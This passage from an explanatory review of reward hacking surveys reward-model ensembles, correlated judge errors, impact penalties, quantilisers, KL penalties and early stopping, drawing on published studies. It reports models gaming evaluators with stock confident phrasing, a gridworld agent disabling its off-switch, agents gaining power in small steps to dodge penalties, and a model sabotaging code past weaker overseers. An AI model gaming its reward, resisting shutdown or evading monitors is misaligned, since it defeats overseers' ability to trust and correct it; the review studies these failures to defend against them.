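- **Uncertainty-weighted:** mean − λ × variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts

The table applies them to three invented answers, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
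|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one model | 5, 5, 5, 5, 15 | 7 | 5 | −1 |
| Fools every model | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the answer that one model overrates above the sound answer, because a single large error can outweigh four accurate scores. The other two rules rank the sound answer above that one. All three rules give the highest reward to the answer that every model overrates.

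The worst-case rule can be too cautious. An answer with scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 5 is probably better than the sound one, but the rule ranks it lower because of the single 5. The uncertainty-weighted rule gives it about 6.9, so it still ranks above the sound one. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats such rules as forms of pessimism and argues that a reward model should produce a probability distribution over scores, which designers can use to derive how much to lower the score.

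The worst-case rule also requires the models to use the same scale. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same question, and only the difference between the two scores matters. A model could therefore add 10 to its score for every answer to a question without changing any comparison. The minimum would then mostly come from whichever model used the lowest numbers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, addressed this by training each model so that the two scores in a pair add up to roughly zero.

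### Two experiments from 2023

Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained five much smaller reward models on its choices, using the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they reversed 25% of the choices to imitate disagreement among people. A small language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the ensemble picked the one with the highest combined score.

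The ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when the reversed choices were included. With reversed choices, searching further eventually lowered the gold score under the mean rule, but not under the two cautious rules.

The cautious rules worked less well when the researchers used PPO to train the language model on the combined reward. The rules reduced the problem, but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty for departing from the original model. With a single reward model, removing the problem required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

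In the runs with reversed choices, the variance among the five reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the uncertainty-weighted reward. This suggests that training on the mean moved the language model towards answers that only some of the reward models overrated, which may be why caution helped.

The main weakness of this experiment is that the gold model is also a reward model. An answer that people would hate would count as a success if the gold model gave it a high score.

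Eisenstein and colleagues used human annotations instead, and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different ones more than half the time.

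The researchers then used ensembles of five reward models to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model judged whether each chosen summary beat one from the original model. With the largest reward models in the ensembles, summaries chosen by a single model won 85.3% of the time on average. Under the mean rule, summaries chosen by five models that shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time, and those chosen by five with separate pretraining won 90%.

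Unlike Coste and colleagues, they found little difference between the rules, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on the summaries. Caution probably helps most when individual models make large errors that the others don't share, as they would after training on many reversed choices.

The ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning on the mean score of five separately pretrained reward models, they found several bad habits:

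- A chat assistant wrote about half its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Summaries of news articles, with a reward for factual accuracy, became shorter and left out numbers.

The reward models scored answers with these habits too similarly for the ensemble to discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the borderline between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers unlike any in the training data. Reinforcement learning pushes a language model towards such answers, which all the reward models may score wrongly in the same way.

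The choice of judge also affected how much reward hacking they could detect. The larger reward model they used as a judge had learned from the same data as the ensemble. When they used a separate language model instead, they found more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with eight internal "experts" and then merge them into one network, which takes less compute to run than an ensemble. Their method mostly got higher gold scores than ensembles of four models under all three rules, though its scores still fell somewhat after peaking. Their gold model learned from the same preference data as the models it was checking, so it may have missed some mistakes it shared with them, as Eisenstein and colleagues' larger reward model did.

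### How much error averaging removes

The benefit of averaging depends on how far the models' errors coincide. Suppose there are J reward models, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances:

Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²

Turning the sum into an average means dividing by J, which divides the variance by J²:

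variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

The table shows how much of a single model's error variance is left.

| Correlation between errors | 5 models | 100 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 26% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 60% | About 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, expanding an ensemble from five models to 100 removes only about another tenth of a single model's error variance. The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so five models make errors about 23% smaller than one model's, and 100 make them about 29% smaller. Designers would gain more by reducing the correlation to 0.25, because five models would then make smaller errors than any number of models at 0.5.

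*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation in language models acting as judges. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

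All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 pairs, and even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one pair, and the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

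An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of most of the 100 people, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of these shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli found that shared difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. In a separate test, which is closer to what reward models do, the judges chose the better of two answers, and the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones.

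### Errors that the scores can't reveal

Designers might hope to catch shared errors by watching for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this fails. Divide each reward model's error into a part c that all the models share and a part u of its own, and suppose that these parts are independent and average zero. Then:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

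expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the scores. The shared part c adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect disagreement, but averaging doesn't reduce c either. An ensemble whose members agree closely can therefore have a large error, and a large ensemble whose members disagree widely can still have an accurate average.

A cleverer calculation on the scores wouldn't solve this. Five reward models might all score an answer 8 because it deserves an 8, or because it deserves a 3 and they all overrate it by 5. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, shared error can't be identified from the models' scores alone without further assumptions. Designers need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as the result of a program that checks the answer.

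Outside evidence contains errors too. If designers compare the ensemble with one stronger judge, that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all the reward models, because the same wrong score enters every comparison. Two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this problem in theory. But when Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. The negative correlation means the judges tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders on open-ended requests, for which automatic checks are hardest to find.

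### Searching for the largest error

A small average error can still do harm if a language model searches for the answers where the error is largest. Afrin and Shihab study the simplest kind of search, in which the model writes K answers and the ensemble selects the one with the highest mean score. If the errors have light tails, the selected answer's score exceeds its true quality, on average, by no more than

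√(2v log K)

plus any constant error that applies to every answer to that question. Here log is the natural logarithm, and v is a measure of the spread of the ensemble's average error, which equals its variance if the errors are normally distributed. The table works out this bound in units of one reward model's standard deviation.

| Answers searched | One model | Five, correlation 0.5 | A hundred, correlation 0.5 | Five, independent |
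|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 2.35 | 2.16 | 1.36 |
| 10,000 | 4.29 | 3.32 | 3.05 | 1.92 |

The bound grows slowly, since searching 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises it by only about 41%. But more searching can cancel the benefit of the ensemble. With five models at a correlation of 0.5, searching about 2,150 answers gives the same bound as searching 100 with a single model.

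The real overstatement may be well below the bound. It can also exceed the bound if the errors have heavy tails, or if continued training on the ensemble's scores leads a language model to answers where the errors no longer average zero.

Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems whose answers a program can check. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and up to five reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, choosing the answer with the highest mean score from all five models gave a correct answer 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer available. That was about 3 percentage points better than single reward models did on average, and the full ensemble overrated the chosen answers less. No other method of combining the scores picked reliably better answers than the mean.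 But only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could easily have missed modest differences between the methods.

### A theorem and an experiment that seem to conflict

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that a large enough ensemble can make an imperfect reward as good as a perfect one. They consider a language model that earns as much reward as possible minus a fixed KL penalty. Their argument has two steps:

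1. Compare a language model trained on an imperfect reward with one trained on the perfect reward. The first falls short in true reward by at most a constant times the typical error of its reward, measured on the original model's answers.
2. Averaging n independently trained reward models shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n, provided that they are right on average about every answer.

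Four times as many reward models therefore halve the limit on the shortfall, and with enough of them it approaches zero.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) report an experiment that seems to show the opposite. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K without giving it the correct answers. An evaluator model read each solution and answered the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "yes". At first this worked about as well as training on the real answers, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. But when training continued, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to repeat its final answer many times and to assert that its conclusion was the only logical one.

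The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and three models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way. The model had again found stock phrases that led most of the evaluators to approve wrong solutions.

It could hardly have done this by fooling only one evaluator, because averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to any low probability. If three evaluators assign "yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it about 31%.

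The theorem and the experiment are compatible because the theorem assumes that there is no shared error. It requires the average score for every answer to converge to the correct score as developers train more reward models of the same kind. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, c is zero, so the only error is u, which averaging removes. The evaluators on GSM8K seem to have shared a tendency to score confident assertions too highly. Averaging a million evaluators with that bias would give a precise estimate of the wrong score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave systematic bias to future work.

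The two cases also differ in how hard the language model optimises. The theorem assumes a fixed KL penalty, and the same paper shows that errors in the reward do more damage as the penalty gets weaker. Rentschler and Roberts describe a training objective with no such penalty, and they deliberately kept training long after accuracy had peaked. A penalty might have delayed or prevented the collapse, but it would not have made the evaluators harder to fool.

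A small amount of outside evidence helped much more than extra evaluators did. Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and showed it the correct answers to a random 1% of the problems. This largely prevented the collapse, and accuracy fell only slightly. When the evaluator saw 10% of the answers, accuracy stayed stable. The language model could not detect which solutions the evaluator could check, so it could not solve those problems honestly and cheat on the rest.

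This remedy works for school maths because somebody knows the answers. For long research reports or business plans, checking the quality of even 1% of the results could be slow and expensive, and the checkers might share some of the evaluators' weaknesses.

### How far an ensemble restrains an agent

Suppose the household robot cooks meals, and five reward models value each meal at 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.1 points. Under the mean rule, n meals are worth n points, and under the worst-case rule they are worth 0.9n. Both totals grow with every meal, so the robot has the same reason to take over the neighbours' kitchens as it would with a single reward model. It would have that reason even if all five estimates were right, because the ensemble only makes the count of points more reliable.

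With the uncertainty-weighted rule, by contrast, the robot stops at 125 meals. The variance of the five estimates is 0.008 for one meal and 0.008n² for n meals, so with λ at 0.5 the reward is n − 0.004n², which is highest at n = 125.

That limit comes from the reward models' disagreement about what a meal is worth, which matters more as the number of meals grows, and not from how many meals anyone needs. If better training brought the estimates ten times closer together, the robot would stop at 12,500 meals, and if the models agreed perfectly, it would never stop. The limit would also disappear if the designers subtracted a multiple of the standard deviation instead of the variance, as Eisenstein and colleagues did in one of their rules. With a multiple of 1, the robot would earn about 0.91 points for every meal, however many it cooked.

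## Penalties for impact and other conservative objectives

Disagreement between reward models happened to stop the robot at 125 meals. Designers can create a stopping point on purpose by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty is one more term in the total that the agent maximises, so whether and where the agent stops depends heavily on how the penalty grows.

Suppose the robot earns n points for cooking n meals and loses λn points for the disruption, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Its total is (1 − λ)n. If λ is 1.01, each meal lowers the total by 0.01 points, so the robot cooks nothing. If λ is 0.99, each meal raises the total by 0.01 points, so the robot cooks as many as it can. No value of λ gives it a reason to cook a moderate number. But if the penalty is 0.01n² points instead, the first meal adds only 0.01 points to the penalty, the fiftieth adds about 1 point, which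 is what a meal earns, and the robot stops at 50.

A penalty therefore moderates an agent only if the penalty for one more unit eventually exceeds the reward for it. A fixed penalty per unit can do this if the reward has diminishing returns. A robot that earns ln n points for cooking n meals and loses 0.01 points per meal stops at 100 meals. A squared penalty doesn't guarantee moderation, because the stopping point rises with the reward per unit. If each meal earns ten points, the robot with the squared penalty cooks 500 meals.

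The designers also have to decide which meals to add together before squaring the total. If they square each day's count separately, the robot cooks 50 meals a day, or 1,500 in a 30-day month, but if they square the monthly total, it cooks 50 in the month. If they count each robot's meals separately, the robot has a reason to build more robots.

### Penalties and hard limits

A rule against cooking more than 50 meals stops the robot at 50, however much each meal is worth. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accept that constraints work well when designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but consider them too rigid as a general defence against side effects. For example, an agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, whatever the reward, because breaking eggs is irreversible.

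With a penalty, the agent can weigh damage against benefit. If a robot loses five points for each object it breaks, it will take a detour that loses one point to avoid breaking a vase, but it will still break three eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points. The drawback is that a large enough reward will outweigh any amount of damage.

Training often turns hard limits into penalties. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) studies language models that maximise some rewards, such as helpfulness, while keeping their average score on others, such as safety, above a threshold. The training algorithm enforces the thresholds by adjusting the weight of each constrained reward, as Moskovitz and colleagues' method does.

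These weights can swing back and forth instead of settling. Suppose the robot can cook 1,000 meals a day, and an algorithm adjusts λ to hold it to 50. While λ is below 1, the robot cooks 1,000, so the algorithm raises λ. Once λ is above 1, the robot cooks none, so the algorithm lowers it. The robot may average 50 meals a day, but only by cooking 1,000 on one day in twenty and none on the others. Li and colleagues point out that standard methods of this kind guarantee good results only on average over training, but developers deploy the model from the last step. Their algorithm predicts the next change in the model and the weights, and they prove that it settles at or near the best permitted behaviour.

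Even then, the thresholds apply to average scores. A model that scores 1 for safety in 99 conversations and −99 in the hundredth averages 0, so it meets a threshold of 0.

### Deciding what counts as impact

Counting meals is easy, but a general penalty has to cover disruptions that nobody listed in advance. Krakovna and colleagues say designers must choose a *baseline*, which is the state of the world to compare with the present one, and a measure of how far the present state deviates from it.

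Using the starting state as the baseline gives an agent a reason to stop people from changing anything. In one gridworld (a simple simulated world made of squares), a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Nobody can restore the starting state once the customer has eaten the sushi, so an agent with this baseline may take the dish off the belt.

Another option is to measure deviation from the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This prevents the interference with the sushi but causes *offsetting*, in which an agent undoes its own good work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a moving belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward, then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

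The *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase off the belt, because afterwards the baseline includes an intact vase. To catch delayed effects, the method has to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because the vase would still be intact at the moment of comparison.

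For the deviation, Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = average over all states s of max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the present state and b is the baseline. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the agent can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. Suppose a room has ten places where the robot can stand and one vase, which is either intact or broken, so there are 20 states. Breaking the vase makes the ten states with an intact vase permanently unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 before the designers multiply it by a weight.

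A simpler measure penalizes the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability adds a penalty for each additional vase, but the amount shrinks quickly. With many vases in the room, breaking k of them leaves only a fraction (1/2)ᵏ of the states reachable. The first vase adds half the maximum penalty, and the tenth adds about a thousandth of it.

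Because this penalty has a ceiling, it is poorly suited to stopping unlimited pursuit. Suppose the designers multiply it by 5 and mistakenly give the robot one point for every vase it breaks. Breaking one vase loses 1.5 points overall. But breaking five gains about 0.2, and each further vase adds nearly a full point, so a robot in a room with a hundred vases breaks them all. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. This would protect a treasured vase better, but the penalty would still have a ceiling with any fixed weights.

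### Using many goals without pursuing them

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure impact with a list of *auxiliary* goals. For each one, the agent estimates Q, the most it could still earn on that goal after taking a given action. The penalty adds up how much each estimate differs from its value if the agent does nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(nothing)|

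scale = Σ Qᵢ(nothing)

total reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

This is called *attainable utility preservation*. The table works through an invented case in which the robot considers walking through a vase on its way to the door.

| Auxiliary goal | Q if it does nothing | Q if it walks through the vase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having intact vases | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keeping the floor clean | 10 | 8 | 2 |
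| Standing by the door | 20 | 21 | 1 |

The penalty is 13 and the scale is 40. At the researchers' usual λ of 0.67, the robot loses about 0.22 points, so a short detour is worthwhile if taking it loses fewer points than that.

Using many objectives this way differs from mixing them. An agent that maximised the sum of the three auxiliary goals would collect vases, scrub floors and guard the door. The agent here earns nothing for achieving those goals, and loses points if it becomes better able to achieve them. It only has to leave its abilities roughly as they were, so the auxiliary goals don't have to be anything that people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their gridworlds. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal usually depends on the same things as the ability to achieve others. For example,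 breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the one the designers left out.

### Gridworld results

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

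| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Full method | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| Never-acted baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Penalty only for lost abilities | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
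| No simulation of later effects | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

The penalty counts gains as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone wouldn't discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If the agent does nothing, someone switches it off and it can no longer achieve any goal. Disabling the switch preserves its abilities, so it loses nothing. When gains count too, staying on is a very large change compared with being shut down.

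The agent also has to look far enough ahead to foresee the shutdown. In a simplified version whose only auxiliary goal is staying switched on, the penalty for disabling the off switch is 1 when only the next step is compared. It rises to 250, at the researchers' usual settings, when the agent is compared with one that has already shut down.

Relative reachability failed two of these tests, but Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five if it used their baseline and also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues' own results partly support this. They tried each measure with each baseline, repeating every test 20 times. With the stepwise baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility left the sushi alone, kept the rescued vase safe and pushed a box where it could be moved back. Agents using the simpler measure pushed the box into a corner with every baseline.

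Those successes depended on a well-chosen penalty weight. For every combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences. Outside a gridworld, designers usually can't measure those preferences.

### How impact penalties can fail

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent stops acting at any moment, the car crashes. The penalty ignores anything the crash would have caused, so the agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task at once.

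Avoiding offsetting can also discourage useful actions. Putting a rescued vase back on the belt and closing a door one has opened both restore the world to how it would have been, but only the first is bad. Under the stepwise baseline, once the robot has walked through, the open door counts as normal and closing it counts as a new disturbance. In the Doors world, where Vamplew and colleagues wanted agents to close doors behind them, the designers would need a separate reward for doing so.

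Doing nothing never incurs a penalty under this baseline, even when a pan is on fire. Putting the fire out would change what the robot could do later, so the penalty discourages it. Designers can rely on the main reward to prevent fires and use the penalty only to limit damage, which is reasonable for a machine with a narrow task. But then they have to list every emergency in which the robot should step in, and the penalty was supposed to shorten the list of things to care about.

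An agent may also find ways to have a large effect while incurring only a small penalty. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the agent's current abilities, so the penalty for growing by 1% stays the same however powerful the agent becomes. Suppose the agent can raise its prospects on every auxiliary goal by 1% at a time, compared with doing nothing. About 700 such steps multiply those prospects a thousandfold, for a total penalty of seven times λ, or about 4.7 points at the usual setting. The same increase in a single step would incur a penalty of about 700 points. An agent whose reward grows with its power therefore has a reason to gain power in small steps. Their experiments couldn't reveal this, because the reward for finishing a task was always 1. The agent might also build a helper that changes the world without changing the agent's own abilities.

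Finally, a strong penalty can make an agent useless. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could achieve nothing else afterward. The penalty then equalled the whole scale, so the reward for success was 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, for the same reason that the robot with λ at 1.01 never cooked.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safest when behaviour changes gradually, as it would for a robot with a squared penalty. For the robot with a flat penalty per meal, lowering λ from 1.01 to 0.99 takes it from cooking no meals to cooking as many as it can.

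### A test with language models

Exact relative reachability is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld, because the agent has to work out whether it can reach every state from every other. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language models by replacing the calculated abilities with language models' judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of games that often reward bad behavior. Sonnet scored each available action for how well it served the player's aims. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the same actions for concerns such as honesty and fairness.

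The penalty for an action was the total difference between the five overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious default, the available action with the fewest ethical violations. The method adjusted λ after every move:

new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (violations − target)

With a target of 0.10, each violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean move lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean moves therefore cancel one violation, and this pushes the violation rate towards one in ten. The table gives averages over ten games of 100 moves.

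| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The penalty cut violations by about 40% at the loosest target, with no sign of a loss in reward. The strictest target reduced the reward by more than a quarter. In a separate coding test, weaker overseers limited how often a stronger model got away with sabotage, though the model solved fewer tasks.

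The method solves the problem of choosing λ, but it requires somebody to notice each violation soon after it happens, which may be just as hard. In the game, further calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations, and the same counts determined the cautious default, so neither the counts nor the default would have reflected a kind of harm that Sonnet overlooked. Overman and Bayati prove that the average violation rate will fall to the target or below in the long run, given a harmless default that the overseers can tell apart from every other action. Over 100 moves with a target of 10%, however, the theorem guarantees only that the rate stays below 31% if λ has to reach 2 before the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that controlling an average is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes.

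### Quantilisers

All these penalties change the score, but the agent still maximises it. Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the maximising itself. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantiliser* starts from a *base distribution*, such as the range of things that human traders do. It ranks those actions by the proxy score, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. A 10% quantiliser acts like a trader chosen at random from the most profitable tenth.

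No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If actions may have hidden costs but no hidden benefits, this limits the average hidden cost:

expected cost for the quantiliser ≤ expected cost for the base distribution / q

Suppose one human plan in 10,000 contains a disaster that does 1,000 points of harm, which the proxy doesn't measure. The average unmeasured harm of a human plan is then 0.1 points. Suppose also that the proxy scores of human plans are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

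| Fraction q | Average proxy score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain imitation) | 50 | 0.1 | 49.9 |
| 10% | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 10 | 89.5 |
| 0.01% | 99.995 | 1,000 | About −900 |

Selecting harder helps at first, because a good plan scores much higher than an average one. After that, the proxy score can rise only a little further, while the possible harm keeps growing. In this example, a q of about 4.5% gives the best guarantee.

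Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains why a weighted sum doesn't limit hidden harm the way a quantiliser does. If an agent maximises a score based partly on the proxy and partly on how closely it imitates people, it still chooses the same plan every time. Suppose people use each of a million plans equally often. The agent then chooses the highest-scoring plan a million times as often as they do. If that plan does 100,000 units of hidden harm and the others do none, the average harm is 0.1 when people choose and 100,000 when the agent does. The quantiliser is safer because it spreads its choices across many plans that people use.

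Taylor proved that no strategy gives a better guarantee than quantilising when the proxy's errors can be very bad but never very good. If the proxy can also miss large benefits, some human plans might hide a great harm and others a great benefit, so that the average looks fine. A quantiliser could then happen to discard the beneficial plans and keep the harmful ones. Carey proved that only pure imitation has a guarantee when hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited.

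Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks, with mixed results. In every task, agents that maximised the proxy found a way to cheat. In the pinball game, for example, the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. Quantilisers did better than those agents at what the designer wanted in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the walking task and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball.

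Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a 10% quantiliser chooses separately on six days, a sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as it was among people. The designers could have it choose a whole six-day plan at once, so that a plan becomes at most ten times as likely, but then they would need examples of whole plans.

The method also requires a safe base distribution and a way to build the agent. A commenter on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantiliser an open problem. Developers can approximate one without special training by having a language model write several answers and keeping the best. If they keep the best of 16, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the original model. But this only limits how far the result departs from the original model, so the original has to be trustworthy.

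### Staying close and stopping early

The KL penalty that developers use when training language models is a softer version of the same idea. It keeps the model closer to familiar answers, where the evaluator's scores are more reliable, as Wang, Tian and colleagues explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

In the ideal case, the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the weight on the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Unlike the weighted sum that Carey criticises, this spreads the model's choices over many answers, but it doesn't cap the multiplier. Suppose the evaluator mistakenly gives a one-in-a-million answer ten points more than every other answer. The model then gives that answer about 2% of the time if β is 1, and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.5. A 10% quantiliser would give it with a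 probability of at most 1 in 100,000.

Developers can also end training before the proxy stops being useful. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in a wide range of small simulated worlds with randomly generated true rewards and proxies. In 19.3% of cases, optimizing the proxy raised the true reward at first but eventually lowered it.

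They explain this geometrically, treating each reward as a direction in the space of possible behaviours. The angle between two rewards measures how much they differ. At first an agent can move almost straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle is less than 90 degrees. Then it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to move along them. Each further change in behaviour brings less proxy reward and may take the agent away from what the designers want.

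The rule is to stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times its maximum, where θ is the largest angle by which the designers think the proxy is likely to be off. That threshold is half the maximum if θ is 30 degrees, and about 17% of it if θ is 10 degrees.

Stopping early prevented every drop in true reward, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule has to prevent a drop for every possible true reward within the chosen angle of the proxy, so it often stops while the actual one is still rising. The guarantee also fails if the proxy is further from the true reward than the designers assumed. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a decline is essential.

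### Pessimistic agents and reward models

A pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst result it considers plausible. Suppose the agent has three models of the world, all consistent with its experience. They predict scores of 10, 10 and −50 for plan A, and 6, 6 and 5 for plan B. The agent chooses B. This resembles worst-case scoring in an ensemble, except that the models can differ about what will happen as well as about how good it is.

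Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have proposed an agent of this kind that can hand control to a human mentor when its prospects look poor. The agent can learn which unfamiliar actions are safe by watching the mentor, whereas a thorough pessimist without one would never try anything new. As with an ensemble, though, the design doesn't protect against a harm that none of the models predict.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build pessimism into a single reward model. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 answers. Then they train it to score the chosen answers lower relative to ordinary ones, while still predicting the human preferences in its data. This removes the advantage of answers that scored highly without support from the data, but answers that people preferred should keep theirs, because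 lowering their scores would make the model's predictions less accurate.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using language models with about a billion parameters. The table shows how often a larger model picked the trained model's summary over a human-written one.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

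Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward failed badly, while training on the pessimistic reward worked well. The pessimistic model did better without the penalty than with it, presumably because the penalty ruled out some good summaries along with the bad ones. But the best result was barely better than the usual ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The main gain is that pessimism can replace the penalty, at least on this task.

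Xu and colleagues prove that the resulting answers will be about as good as those from any comparable method of choosing answers that the data covers well. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and pessimism can't recover a preference missing from the data.

### Compared with plain mixing

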